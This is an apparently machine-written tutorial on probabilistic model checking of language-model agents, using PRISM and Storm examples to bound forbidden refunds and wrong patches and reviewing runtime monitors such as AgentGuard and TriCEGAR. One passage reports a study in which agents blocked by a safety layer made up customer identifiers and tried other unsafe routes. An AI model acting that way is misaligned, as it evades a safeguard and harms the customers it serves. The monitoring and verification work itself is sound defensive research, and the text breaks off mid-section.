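# Probabilistic and Statistical Model Checking of Language-Model Agents

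## Agent loops, Markov models and the questions a model checker answers

Probabilistic model checking is an automated method for computing how likely a system is to behave in a given way. An engineer describes the system as a set of states with probabilities of moving between them, and writes a property in a formal language. A program called a model checker then computes the probability that the property holds. Researchers proposed the first algorithms in the 1980s and built industrial-strength tools in the 2000s, according to Kwiatkowska and Parker's tutorial *Advances in Probabilistic Model Checking*. Engineers have since used the method on wireless and security protocols, power management and models of biological processes. Statistical model checking estimates the same probabilities from many simulated or real runs.

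A language-model agent is a program that repeatedly calls a language model and acts on the output. In *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues reviewed 38 studies on making such agents safe and found one based on a Markov model, the runtime monitor ProbGuard. They also name a second, AgentGuard, from outside their sample. They do not list two papers that appeared only in the autumn of 2025. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* checks models that pick each action from the current state alone, and *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* checks generated text.

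### The scaffold and its loop

The language model in an agent only produces text. An ordinary program around the model, called the scaffold, does the rest. *Agent harnesses*, a page in the software company Modular's handbook, calls this program a harness and lists its functions: it keeps the state of the conversation, offers tools, executes approved actions, returns the results, and determines whether to prompt the model again or stop.

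In each pass through the loop, the scaffold builds a prompt from the task and the record so far and sends it to the model. This request and the output it returns make up a model call. If the output contains a request for a tool, such as a database lookup, the scaffold runs the tool and adds the result to the record. The scaffold then stops or starts another pass. In *Building effective agents*, the developer Willison quotes the AI company Anthropic as saying that agents should get "ground truth" from tool results at each step, and that a maximum number of iterations is a common stopping condition.

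Suppose an agent handles refund requests for a payments company and can look up an order, verify the customer's identity and pay money back. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) describes a similar case, in which a team ships a refund agent that completed 72% of tasks at the first attempt on τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service work with tools. The team wants to know how the agent would do with a larger step budget or with a fallback search tool. It also has an internal dashboard that shows how often five runs in a row all succeed. If each run succeeded independently with probability 0.72, that figure would be 0.72 to the fifth power, or about 0.19. But the team can't answer the other two questions from the pass rate, which counts all successes alike, whether they took one call or nine, and all failures alike, whether the agent politely failed to help or paid a stranger.

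### Markov chains and Markov decision processes

A Markov chain (in full, a discrete-time Markov chain or DTMC) is a set of states with fixed probabilities of moving from one to the next that depend only on the current state. A small chain for the refund agent has four states. In "calling", the scaffold is about to call the model. The other three are endings: "refunded" (the agent has settled the request correctly), "handed over" (a person takes the case) and "forbidden" (the agent has paid without verifying the customer). Each pass through the loop is one transition. In this example, a pass leads to "refunded" with probability 0.54, back to "calling" with 0.25, to "handed over" with 0.20 and to "forbidden" with 0.01. These numbers are invented, but they reproduce the 72%.

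A Markov chain is a tuple (S, s₀, T, L), where S is the set of states and s₀ is the initial state. T(s, s′) is the probability of moving from s to s′, and for each s these probabilities sum to 1 over all s′. L attaches labels such as "forbidden" to states. An ending is a state that leads back to itself with probability 1.

The probability of a particular path is the product of the probabilities along it. The reachability probability of a set of states B, written Pr(F B) with F for "eventually", is the probability that a run ever enters B. For "forbidden" it adds up the runs that go wrong on the first call, on the second, and so on:

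0.01 + 0.25 × 0.01 + 0.25² × 0.01 + … = 0.01 / 0.75 ≈ 0.0133

So one run in 75 ends in a forbidden payment, although only one call in 100 produces one. The same calculation for "refunded" gives 0.54 / 0.75 = 0.72. Expected cost is calculated in a similar way. Each state or transition carries a cost, the costs add up along a path, and the expected cost is the average of these totals over all paths, weighted by probability. At a cost of 1 per model call, the refund agent has an expected cost of 1 / 0.75, or about 1.33 calls per run.

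The condition that only the current state matters is strong. In this chain, it means that the third call has the same odds as the first. If the scaffold stops after four calls, or if the model does worse after a failed attempt, the state has to include the number of calls so far.

Suppose the team has not yet chosen a prompt. A longer prompt tells the model to ask for missing details before it acts, which leads to more repeat calls and fewer forbidden payments.

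| Prompt | refunded | calling again | handed over | forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| plain | 0.54 | 0.25 | 0.200 | 0.010 |
| careful | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.148 | 0.002 |

With both rows available in "calling", the model is a Markov decision process (MDP). Each state offers one or more actions, and the chosen action fixes the probabilities of the next state. Formally, an MDP is a tuple (S, s₀, Act, T, L), where Act is the set of actions and T(s, a) is a probability distribution over next states for every action a available in s. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on the model checker Storm, describes a Markov chain as an MDP with one choice per state.

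Nondeterminism is a choice to which the model assigns no probability. A policy, also called a scheduler, strategy or adversary, settles every such choice by mapping the history of a run so far to an action. Fixing a policy turns the MDP into a Markov chain, where questions of probability have a single answer. Without a fixed policy, a model checker can report only the minimum and maximum over all policies.

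For the refund agent, the policy "always plain" refunds 72% of requests and makes a forbidden payment in one run in 75. "Always careful" refunds 75% and lowers forbidden payments to one run in 300, but uses 1.67 calls per run instead of 1.33. With a limit of four calls, "always careful" succeeds in 73.1% of runs and "always plain" in 71.7%, but a policy that is careful for the first two calls and plain for the last two reaches 73.8%. Much of the careful prompt's advantage comes from leaving the agent able to try again, which helps less as the limit approaches. The definition therefore lets a policy depend on the history and not just on the current state.

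### Three questions in PCTL

Probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL), which Hans Hansson and Bengt Jonsson published in 1994, is the usual language for putting questions to a model checker. A formula has two layers. The inner layer describes a run: F "x" means that the run eventually reaches a state labelled x, and "x" U "y" ("until") that it reaches y and passes only through x-states before that. The outer layer, the operator P, compares the probability of such runs with a bound. A state s satisfies P<p [ψ] exactly when the runs that start in s and fit the description ψ have a total probability below p. In the notation of PRISM, another widely used model checker, three questions about the refund agent look like this:

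- Does the agent take the forbidden action in fewer than 1% of runs? `P<0.01 [ F "forbidden" ]`. The answer is no with the plain prompt (1.33%) and yes with the careful one (0.33%).
- How likely is the agent to finish the task within four steps? `P=? [ F<=4 "refunded" ]`. With the plain prompt the answer is 0.717. The bound counts transitions of the model, so if a model has one state for the call and another for the tool run, four passes through the loop come to eight steps. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* gives this quantity the name d-step reliability, for a limit of d steps.
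- How many model calls does a run take on average? `R{"calls"}=? [ F "stopped" ]`, where "stopped" labels all three endings and "calls" is a cost of 1 per call. The answer for the plain prompt is 1.33.

The R operator is an extension of the original logic. PRISM's manual uses the term "rewards" even when the numbers are costs. It defines the expected cost of reaching a target as infinite whenever the probability of reaching it is below 1. The expected number of calls until "refunded" is therefore infinite, because 28% of the runs never get there.

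On an MDP, a bound must hold for every policy. If the choice of prompt is still open, `P<0.01 [ F "forbidden" ]` is therefore false, even though the careful prompt alone would satisfy it. `Pmin=?` and `Pmax=?` return the lowest and highest probabilities over all policies, here 0.33% and 1.33%, and `Rmin=?` and `Rmax=?` do the same for expected costs.

The logic can also express rules about order. In a larger model with separate states for verification and payment, `P<0.01 [ !"verified" U "paid" ]` requires that the agent pays before any verification in fewer than 1% of runs (`!` means "not"). Dantas and colleagues propose the same treatment for the rule that an agent must authenticate before it reads data.

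### Chance, choice and ignorance

Volk and colleagues explain their tool with First Orchard, a children's board game. The players throw a die with six equally likely faces. If it shows the raven, a raven moves a step towards the orchard. The players lose if the raven arrives before they have picked all the fruit. The throw is a matter of chance, because its outcome varies but the odds are known. If the die shows the basket, the player picks any fruit, and this is an open choice because nobody assigns a probability to the pick. Suppose the die may be loaded and somebody has thrown it thirty times to find out. The raven face then has a definite probability, but the players know it only roughly. This is ignorance, which is easy to confuse with chance and open choice.

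An agent's randomness comes mainly from the model call, because the same prompt can produce different actions on different runs. The probability of 0.54 in the refund chain also averages over customers, some of whom write clearer requests than others. More data improves the estimate of this probability but does not make the next call more predictable.

Kwiatkowska and Parker list unknown environments, the order in which parallel components act, and a controller's decisions as sources of open choices. For an agent, these might be the customer's behaviour, the order in which two tools return, and the team's choice of prompt. The mathematics is the same for all three, but the meaning of the result depends on who chooses. When the team chooses, it can achieve the maximum probability of success by adopting the best policy. When the customer chooses, only the minimum is guaranteed. An MDP that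 contains both kinds of choice uses a single policy for all of them, so its maximum assumes that the customer cooperates with the team. Modelling the team and the customer as separate decision-makers requires a stochastic game, which generalises the MDP to two players.

Ignorance is the least visible of the three because a point estimate hides it. Suppose the team estimated the 0.01 probability of a forbidden payment from 2 such payments in 200 recorded calls. The usual exact 95% confidence interval then runs from about 0.1% to 3.6% per call. If the chance of a repeat call stays at 0.25, the share of runs with a forbidden payment could be anywhere from roughly 0.2% to 4.8%, so the team can't yet tell whether it is below 1%. A model checker given only the 0.01 would still return 0.0133, to any number of digits, because it computes an exact result for the model without accounting for uncertainty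 in the model's probabilities.

Treating unknown distributions as nondeterministic choices, as Kwiatkowska and Parker recommend, is conservative but discards too much information for a model call. If the outcome of the call is an open choice, some policy picks "forbidden" every time, so the maximum probability is 1 regardless of the 200 recorded calls. Interval models, which confine each probability between two bounds, and parametric models, which replace it with a symbol, keep the information in the data.

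### Why model calls get probabilities

An agent can be verified without probabilities. AgentVerify, a system reviewed by Dantas and colleagues, embeds the language model in a finite-state machine as a "non-deterministic oracle", so any call may return any of the modelled outputs. A rule that passes this check holds whatever the model writes, even if someone tries to manipulate it, provided that the scaffold behaves as described.

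When the model may return any permitted output, the checker can prove only guarantees that the scaffold enforces. If the payment tool refuses to run until the identity check has succeeded, "forbidden" is unreachable and the proof is easy. Without that gate, the checker finds a run that ends in a forbidden payment but can't determine whether such runs occur once in 75 or once in 75 million. It also can't prove that the agent completes the task, because the permitted outputs include useless text on every call and no gate in the scaffold can force the model to do the task. A refund agent with no limit on calls has a possible run that goes on forever, so "every run stops" is false. In the Markov chain, that run has probability 0, because 0.25 multiplied by itself repeatedly approaches 0, so `P>=1 [ F "stopped" ]` is true.

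Some evidence suggests that "how often" matters in practice. In their survey, Dantas and colleagues report a study on τ-bench in which a safety layer intercepted up to 94% of the agents' unsafe actions, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. Blocked agents made up customer identifiers and tried other unsafe routes. This is a single study of two open-weight models, and Dantas and colleagues give the finding their lowest grade of certainty, but it shows that a safety layer can block many unsafe actions while the agents still complete few tasks safely and correctly. They recommend stating safety rules for agents in the form "the agent violates the policy with probability less than ε".

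That recommendation goes too far if it means replacing gates that would work. A measured ε applies to the conditions under which it was measured, and a customer who is trying to trick the agent does not act at random. If the scaffold can recognise and refuse a forbidden action, refusing it in code is better than relying on a small probability that it will happen. Probabilities are for questions the scaffold cannot settle: how often the agent finishes, how many calls it needs, and how often it makes a mistake that no gate would catch, such as refunding a verified customer the wrong amount.

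## Writing an agent loop as a Markov decision process

The refund agent needed only one working state because nothing limited its retries. Most scaffolds set a limit, and some let the agent work in more than one way. For example, a coding agent might have three attempts to fix a bug. In each attempt, the model writes a patch and a separate model call reviews it. The scaffold submits the patch after one approving review on the fast route, or after two on the careful route. A rejection uses up the attempt.

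| Route | correct patch submitted | wrong patch submitted | rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| fast | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| careful | 0.45 | 0.01 | 0.54 |

These numbers are invented, but *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) derives a formula that gives nearly the same ones. Suppose the model writes a wrong patch with probability ε, and a review approves a wrong patch with probability p_a and rejects a right one with probability p_r. If the reviews err independently, an attempt with t reviews submits a correct patch with probability (1 − ε)(1 − p_r)^t and a wrong one with probability ε · p_a^t. With ε = 0.2 and p_a = p_r = 0.25, these probabilities are 0.60 and 0.05 after one review, and 0.45 and 0.0125 after two. The second review therefore stops three quarters of the wrong patches that got past the first, but also a quarter of the right ones. It would help less if both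 reviews tended to miss the same mistakes, which is likely when the same model does both.

### What goes into the state

A coding agent's full state includes its context, its memory and every file in the repository. A state abstraction reduces this to a few variables. These must capture whatever affects the probabilities of the next step and whatever the team wants to check. Volk and colleagues' model of the Orchard game includes the fruit on the trees and the position of the raven. It leaves out the number of players, who all cooperate, and the contents of the basket, which don't affect who wins. Two variables are enough for the coding agent: the stage (working, correct patch submitted, wrong patch submitted) and the number of attempts left.

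Without the counter, a model can match the agent's overall success rate but give wrong predictions in the middle of a run. Suppose the agent always takes the fast route, and someone fits a model to its logs with a single state for "patch rejected". Given enough runs, this model reproduces the overall success rate of 88%, so a check against the benchmark score would not reveal the error. But after two rejections, its estimate of the chance of success is 81%, because it pools the first, second and third rejections. The true chance is 60%, since only one attempt remains.

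Other agents need flags as well. To measure how often an agent commits untested code, the team needs to add a "tests passed" flag to the state and reset it after any edit to the code. Each yes/no flag can double the number of states. A counter without an upper limit is worse, as Volk and colleagues warn, because the tool that builds the model may never finish exploring new states. Their full Orchard model has about 22,500 states, while a version with two kinds of fruit and two pieces of each has 90.

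*The 4/δ Bound* (2025) models a pipeline that generates and verifies code as a Markov chain with four working stages, a final state called "Verified", and no counter. Each stage succeeds with probability δ and otherwise repeats, so a stage takes 1/δ tries on average and the whole pipeline takes 4/δ. The paper justifies the Markov assumption on the grounds that language models generate text token by token from a limited context window. This is a good argument if the state is the entire context, but it doesn't carry over to a state that records only the current stage, because a stage that has already failed three times may well be harder than average.

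The same problem affects the coding agent. A rejection is evidence that the bug is hard, so the second attempt is probably less likely to succeed than the first, but the table does not include this effect. Zhao and colleagues found a similar effect when they ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on chains of 16 arithmetic steps. Error rates varied sharply from state to state, so a single rate did not describe the samples. Yet the average rate of 4.9% per step predicted the success of whole chains fairly well, with a forecast of 44.8% against 51 successes in 100. A team that needs only the average may be able to use the simpler state. Otherwise it can add a variable such as "has failed before" and test on its own logs whether the history still matters.

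### Steps, chance and choice

In the coding model, one step is one attempt, even though an attempt takes several language-model calls and tool runs. `F<=2` therefore means "within two attempts". Smaller steps would let the team ask about the order of events inside an attempt, but the model would need more states and the team would have to estimate more probabilities.

The size of a step in the Markov decision process is separate from the amount of work the agent does per call. Changing the amount of work per call changes the agent, so the old probabilities no longer apply. When Zhao and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra solve chains of 16 linked maths problems in a single call, it got 65 of 70 final answers right. With one problem per call and a check on each answer, it got all 70 right.

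In the coding model, the action is the route, and the outcome of the attempt is then drawn at random. The route is still an open choice, which the developers might fix in the scaffold or leave to the language model.

The order of choices and random outcomes matters because a policy can see the whole state. Suppose a modeller splits each attempt into two steps. The first randomly produces a right or wrong patch, and the second lets the policy choose between "submit" and "try again". The best policy then submits only right patches, so the minimum probability of a wrong submission is 0. No real scaffold could follow this policy, because it can't observe which patches are right. The coding model avoids the problem by drawing the outcome only after the policy chooses a route.

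When the state must include facts hidden from the agent, a partially observable MDP restricts the policy to information the agent could have. Volk and colleagues demonstrate this with a version of Orchard in which somebody secretly steals fruit before the game. The probability of winning is 0.666 for a policy that can observe the trees and 0.660 for one that can't. The restricted model also takes much longer to check.

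The last decision is which states to label as success or failure. A run here can end with a correct patch, a wrong patch, or the agent giving up after three rejections in a row. Giving up is a failure if the property measures how useful the agent is, but it does no damage to the code. Giving each ending its own label lets whoever writes the property decide whether giving up counts as failure. The scaffold can't assign the labels "correct" and "wrong", since the reviews approved both kinds of patch, so these labels have to come from later evidence, such as hidden tests or a maintainer's judgement.

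### The coding agent in PRISM

A model in the PRISM language consists of modules with variables and commands. A command has an optional action name in square brackets, a condition called the guard, and a list of updates with their probabilities. A prime marks the new value of a variable.

```
// A coding agent with three attempts to fix a bug
mdp

module agent

  // 0: working
  // 1: correct patch submitted
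  // 2: wrong patch submitted
  stage : [0..2] init 0;

  // attempts left
  left : [0..3] init 3;

  // one attempt on the fast route
  [fast] stage=0 & left>0 ->
      0.60 : (stage'=1)
    + 0.05 : (stage'=2)
    + 0.35 : (left'=left-1);

  // one attempt on the careful route
  [careful] stage=0 & left>0 ->
      0.45 : (stage'=1)
    + 0.01 : (stage'=2)
    + 0.54 : (left'=left-1);

  // a finished run stays where it is
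  [done] stage>0 | left=0 -> true;

endmodule

label "correct" = stage=1;
label "wrong"   = stage=2;
label "gaveup"  = stage=0 & left=0;
label "stopped" = stage>0 | left=0;

// cost: one per attempt
rewards "attempts"
  [fast]    true : 1;
  [careful] true : 1;
endrewards
```

The probabilities in each command must sum to one, and every update needs its own parentheses. A variable that an update doesn't mention keeps its value. The update `true` changes nothing, so it gives finished runs their self-loop. The guard `left>0` keeps the counter within its range. Starting from three attempts, the model can reach ten states: four in which the agent has not submitted a patch (with 3, 2, 1 or 0 attempts left) and three for each kind of submission.

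The commands `fast` and `careful` have the same guard, so both are available whenever the agent is working. In an MDP, PRISM leaves the choice between them open. If the first keyword were `dtmc` instead of `mdp`, PRISM would display a warning and pick each command with probability one half. It would still produce an answer, but for an agent that chooses at random before every attempt.

### AgentGuard: states defined by hand

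None of the studies that Dantas and colleagues reviewed checks PCTL properties of agents' plans with a tool like PRISM. *AgentGuard* (Koohestani, 2025) presents a prototype that does something close to this for an agent's recorded behaviour. The prototype monitors an agent as it runs and keeps a model of it up to date.

In AgentGuard, a state is a snapshot of the agent's progress, such as whether it has written tests and whether they pass. The actions are the agent's tools, and each possible outcome of a tool call has a probability. For example, a test suite may pass, fail or time out. Developers list the states, actions and properties in a configuration file and add a logging call to the agent's code. Each log entry records a state, a tool and the next state. A background process counts these transitions, converts the counts into probabilities, writes the MDP as PRISM code and passes it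 to Storm. If a result crosses a threshold, AgentGuard can alert a person or trigger an automatic response.

Koohestani illustrates this with RepairAgent, a bug-fixing agent that has 14 tools and whose scaffold already follows a finite-state machine. The states are the machine's stages, such as "Collect information" and "Try to fix the bug", plus end states for success and failure. AgentGuard then queries the model for the maximum probability of success, the minimum expected number of cycles before the run ends, and the maximum probability that the agent never writes a fix. The example shows that the components work together, but Koohestani does not compare any computed probability with how often RepairAgent succeeds.

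AgentGuard treats the language model's pick of a tool as an open choice and only the result of the tool call as random. The coding model above instead treats everything the language model does within an attempt as part of the random outcome.

### States learned from traces

Writing the states by hand takes work, and a change to the agent can make them obsolete. *TriCEGAR* (Koohestani, Görpelioğlu and colleagues, 2026) replaces them with a decision tree learned from traces. At each tool call, the system saves the values of variables the developers selected, such as the flag `testsPassed` or the number of iterations. Each branching point of the tree is a yes/no question about one variable, and each leaf is a state.

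The learning algorithm chooses the question that best predicts which tool the agent will call next. For a set B of snapshots that a question divides into B₁ and B₀, it computes the information gain

IG = H(B) − (|B₁|/|B|) · H(B₁) − (|B₀|/|B|) · H(B₀)

where H is the entropy of the next tool. Suppose the agent ran the tests after four of eight snapshots and committed its code after the other four. The entropy is then 1 bit. If `testsPassed` is true in exactly the four snapshots before a commit, the question removes all uncertainty and gains 1 bit. If it divides them into groups of three to one and one to three, the gain is only 0.19 bits. The algorithm stops when no question gains enough.

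The next tool is a convenient prediction target because it is easy to observe, but two situations can lead to the same tool and still have different chances of success. If the coding agent takes the fast route however many attempts remain, splitting on the number of attempts left does not help predict the next tool. The tree then omits the counter, and the model again gives 81% instead of the correct 60%.

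TriCEGAR is named after counterexample-guided abstraction refinement (CEGAR), a method for refining states that are too coarse. When the model checker finds a violation, the system is supposed to look for matching steps in the recorded traces. If it finds none, it splits the state responsible and checks again. Koohestani and colleagues describe this loop but leave the probabilistic version for later work, so the prototype uses the initial tree and rebuilds it periodically.

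They tried the prototype on a simple agent that reads and writes files. They generated 1,000 baseline traces from randomised file operations and 1,000 test traces with deliberate anomalies, such as extreme lengths or an unusual ratio of reads to writes. The system detected both kinds, but it also raised many false alarms about the ratio. They report no rates. They suspect that some states lump together too many patterns, which the missing refinement loop should correct.

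The anomaly score may be part of the problem, because it multiplies the probabilities of each tool's outcomes and leaves out how often the agent picks each tool. An unusual ratio of reads to writes comes mainly from which tools the agent picks, so the score can reflect it only indirectly.

Among other methods for learning states, the simplest is in *Automata from Agent Traces* (Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues, 2026), which uses the agent's last activity as the state. On twelve public datasets, this gave automata with 7 to 43 states that could replay nearly all steps of unseen runs. One automaton, built from the traces of four language models on the customer-service benchmark tau2-bench, could replay the runs of each model. This suggests that the scaffold and the tasks largely determine which transitions occur, so a team that switches models might keep its states and remeasure only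 the transition probabilities.

The rule has two drawbacks for safety questions. Merging states creates runs that never happened. If an agent searches, edits, searches again and then executes the code, the automaton merges both searches into one state, so it also allows a run that searches and then executes without any edit. Cho and colleagues also delete transitions that occur only once in the data, unless a state has no other continuation. This removes noise when predicting the next step, but it could remove the only recorded case of a forbidden action.

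*Measuring the Unmeasurable* instead groups steps by similarity, using features such as the type of tool, a retry flag and the error code, and treats success and failure as separate end states. In *ATLAS*, Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues (2026) first use a language model to sort an agent's actions and observations into categories. The Alergia algorithm then arranges the categorised traces in a tree and merges points whose continuations look statistically alike. Because it compares continuations, Alergia can in principle detect a hidden variable such as the number of attempts left. This takes data, however, and *ATLAS* used 20 runs for each of the 12 machines that its penetration-testing agent tried to break into.

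### Minimum and maximum failure probabilities

The last two methods produce Markov chains, in which the agent's habits are part of the probabilities. AgentGuard and TriCEGAR produce MDPs, and there the habits disappear. Koohestani gives the example that RepairAgent, after forming a hypothesis, searches the code base 75% of the time and looks for similar API calls 25% of the time. TriCEGAR's formula shows what happens to such numbers. If C(s, a) counts how often the agent used tool a in state s, and C(s, a, s′) how often this led to s′, then

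P(s, a, s′) = C(s, a, s′) / C(s, a)

The division removes how often the agent chose each tool. If RepairAgent reversed those frequencies to 25% and 75%, and each tool led to the same results as before, the MDP and every minimum and maximum computed from it would be the same.

As with the refund agent, the meaning of these two numbers depends on who makes the choices. Křetínský (2023), in *Recent Advances in Model Checking*, sets out the four cases:

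| | Best case, if the team controls the choices | Worst case, if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of failure | minimum | maximum |
| Probability of success | maximum | minimum |

For the coding agent, the minimum probability of submitting a wrong patch is 1.8% and the maximum is 7.4%. Suppose the language model picks the route and, in the logs, takes the fast one 75% of the time. An average attempt then submits a wrong patch with probability 0.75 × 0.05 + 0.25 × 0.01 = 0.04 and ends in a rejection with probability 0.3975. Over three attempts, the probability of submitting a wrong patch is 0.04 × (1 + 0.3975 + 0.3975²), or 6.2%. If the team relied on the minimum to promise fewer than 5% wrong patches, the promise would be false. The team could make the same mistake with the 4.9% that results when the keyword `dtmc` accidentally turns the choice of route into a coin toss.

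TriCEGAR makes this mistake. Koohestani and colleagues use the open choice to represent uncertainty about how the agent selects tools, and they call the resulting bounds conservative indicators of risk. But the prototype computes the maximum probability of success and the minimum probability of failure. Both assume the most favorable choice of tools, and if every run ends in either success or failure, they sum to 1. The paper suggests a warning when the minimum failure probability exceeds a threshold. Such a warning would deserve attention, because it means that every way of choosing among the recorded tools gives a failure probability above the threshold. But the absence of a warning tells us almost nothing about how often the agent fails now, because the agent may not be making the most favorable choices.

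AgentGuard has the same weakness when it uses the maximum probability of success to predict whether RepairAgent will fix a bug. It also treats a very high minimum expected number of cycles as a sign of loops. But an agent that keeps calling the same search tool can have a low minimum if some other sequence of recorded tools ends quickly. Small samples inflate the maximum further. If the agent tried a tool once in some state and then succeeded, the raw counts give that tool a success rate of 100%, so the maximum probability of success from that state is also 100%.

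A safety claim about an agent that picks its own tools needs the maximum probability of failure. Writing the claim as a bound, such as `P<0.05 [ F "wrong" ]`, avoids using the minimum by mistake, because PRISM checks a bound against every policy. The coding agent does not satisfy this bound. The minimum becomes relevant if the developers can make the scaffold always take the careful route. They can then delete the `fast` command from the model, which lowers the maximum to 1.8%.

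The maximum can also be too pessimistic to be useful. AgentGuard queries the maximum probability that RepairAgent never writes a fix. This is conservative, but if every state offers some other tool, a policy can avoid `write_fix` forever and the answer is 1. To describe how the agent actually behaves, the team has to restore the observed frequencies by fixing a policy. A policy can be random, like the one in *Automated Verification Techniques for Probabilistic Systems*, by Forejt, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, that takes a risky action with probability 0.4 on the first occasion and a safe one otherwise. Fixing the policy at the observed 75% turns the coding model into a Markov chain with a single answer of 6.2%.

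That answer holds only while the agent keeps choosing between the two routes at the same rates, which a new prompt or a new version of the language model may change. The maximum of 7.4% holds for any mixture of the routes, as long as each route's outcome probabilities stay the same. But if the Markov decision process is learned from logs, the maximum covers only the tools that the agent has already used in each state.

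## Computing the probabilities with PRISM and Storm

If the coding agent always takes the fast route, its model is a Markov chain, and a model checker sets up one equation per state. Let x₃, x₂ and x₁ be the probabilities of ending with a correct patch when the agent has 3, 2 or 1 attempts left. With the fast route's probabilities of 0.60 for a correct patch and 0.35 for a rejection, this gives x₁ = 0.60, x₂ = 0.60 + 0.35 · x₁ = 0.81 and x₃ = 0.60 + 0.35 · x₂ = 0.8835. The same steps give the other entries:

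| Route | correct | wrong | gives up | average attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| always fast | 0.8835 | 0.0736 | 0.0429 | 1.47 |
| always careful | 0.8242 | 0.0183 | 0.1575 | 1.83 |

Target states have the value 1, and states that can't reach the target have the value 0. The value of any other state is the average of its successors' values, weighted by the transition probabilities. The tool first finds the states with value 0 by searching the graph of possible transitions. Without this step, the equations could have many solutions, because a state that only leads back to itself gives x = x, which any number satisfies.

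### The fundamental matrix

For a chain, one matrix contains the answers to several questions. Let Q hold the transition probabilities among the working states, and R those from working states to endings. The fundamental matrix is

N = (I − Q)⁻¹ = I + Q + Q² + …

where I is the identity matrix. The entry in row i and column j is the expected number of visits to state j in a run that starts in state i. For the fast route, N looks like this:

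| from / to | 3 left | 2 left | 1 left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 left | 1 | 0.35 | 0.1225 |
| 2 left | 0 | 1 | 0.35 |
| 1 left | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The top row adds up to 1.4725, the average number of attempts. Multiplying N by R gives the probability of each ending. For a correct patch, this is 1.4725 × 0.60 = 0.8835.

We can also use the matrix to check published formulas. For the four-stage pipeline in *The 4/δ Bound*, the top row of N adds up to 4/δ. The paper also gives (4 − 3δ)/δ as the "exact" expected number of steps. This can't be right for four stages in a row, because it gives one step instead of four when δ = 1.

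With a limit of d steps, the probability of success is

R(d) = e (I − Q^d) N R₊

where R₊ is the column of R for success and e is a row vector that picks out the starting state. The part that the limit cuts off is e Q^d N R₊. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* uses it to work out how many steps an agent needs, which was one of the questions about the refund agent. There, the missing part is 0.72 × 0.25^d, or 0.3 percentage points for a limit of four calls. A larger budget would gain almost nothing, provided that later calls have the same odds as earlier ones.

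### Value iteration and the best policy

If the choice of route is open, each equation contains a maximum or a minimum. These are the Bellman equations. For the highest probability of reaching a target, they are

x(s) = max over actions a of Σ T(s, a)(s′) · x(s′)

with the sum over all next states s′. For the coding agent, they can again be solved from the last attempt backwards:

| Attempts left | value of fast | value of careful | best route |
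|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.45 | fast |
| 2 | 0.60 + 0.35 × 0.60 = 0.81 | 0.45 + 0.54 × 0.60 = 0.774 | fast |
| 3 | 0.60 + 0.35 × 0.81 = 0.8835 | 0.45 + 0.54 × 0.81 = 0.8874 | careful |

The best policy uses the careful route on the first attempt and the fast route on the next two. It ends with a correct patch in 88.74% of runs, more than either route achieves alone, and with a wrong patch in 4.65%. Compared with the fast route, the careful route lowers the chance of immediate success by 0.15 but raises the chance of another attempt by 0.19. The careful route is therefore better only if the agent's probability of eventual success, given another attempt, is above 0.15 / 0.19, or about 0.79. That probability is 0.81 after the first attempt, when two remain, but 0.60 after the second, when one remains.

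Value iteration automates this calculation. It starts with 1 for target states and 0 for all others, then repeatedly inserts the current values into the right-hand sides of the equations. After n passes, the value of a state is the highest probability of reaching the target within n steps. Three passes are enough for the coding agent, because the number of attempts left can only fall. In a model with loops, the values may keep rising towards the answer without reaching it.

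Two common alternatives are policy iteration and linear programming. Policy iteration starts with an arbitrary policy, computes its values and switches to better actions, repeating until no switch helps. Linear programming turns the equations into inequalities for a standard solver. *Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (2024) describes linear programming as the most suitable approach in theory, because it gives exact answers in polynomial time, but says it often performs worse than other methods on models with more than a few thousand states.

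To extract a policy, the tool records the best action in each state. For maximum probabilities, Forejt and colleagues say it should replace a recorded action only if the new one is strictly better. Suppose the coding agent could also reread a file, which doesn't change the state. Rereading then has the same value as the state itself, so it eventually ties with the best action. If the tool then recorded rereading instead, it would return a policy that rereads the file forever and never submits a patch.

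The team can then check other properties under the extracted policy. Volk and colleagues do this for the Orchard game. The probability that the players pick all the cherries before the raven arrives is 0.77 under the policy that is best for winning and 0.91 under a policy aimed at picking the cherries. Under the policy that is best for correctness, the coding agent gives up in 6.6% of runs and uses 1.73 attempts on average.

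For expected costs, the equations add the cost of the chosen action to the average value of the next states. Zero-cost actions cause a problem. If rereading a file has zero cost and changes nothing, value iteration for the minimum cost starts at 0 and stays there, because a policy can reread the file forever without adding to the total. Forejt and colleagues explain that the tool has to remove such zero-cost loops first.

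### Several objectives at once

A team usually wants many correct patches and few wrong ones. Computing a separate optimum for each goal does not help, because the two optimal policies may differ. Multi-objective model checking instead looks for a single policy that meets all the requirements. For example, this query asks for the highest probability of a correct patch with at most 3% wrong ones:

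`multi(Pmax=? [ F "correct" ], P<=0.03 [ F "wrong" ])`

The coding agent has eight policies that fix a route for each attempt. Only three are worth considering, since each of the others produces fewer correct patches and more wrong ones than one of these three:

| Attempts 1, 2, 3 | correct | wrong |
|---|---|---|
| careful, fast, fast | 0.8874 | 0.0465 |
| careful, careful, fast | 0.8680 | 0.0300 |
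| careful, careful, careful | 0.8242 | 0.0183 |

"Always fast" is not among them. With a limit of 3%, the best policy is "careful, careful, fast". With a limit of 2.5%, the best policy is randomized. It takes the careful route twice and then the fast route with probability 0.57, which gives 84.9% correct patches. Tools solve such queries with a linear program or with repeated ordinary checks (Hensel, Junges and colleagues, *The Probabilistic Model Checker Storm*, 2020).

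### When value iteration stops too early

Suppose an agent watches a server. At each check, it raises a correct alarm with probability 0.0006 and a false alarm with probability 0.0004, and either alarm ends the run. Otherwise it waits for the next check. The probability that the run ends with a correct alarm is 0.0006 / 0.001 = 0.6.

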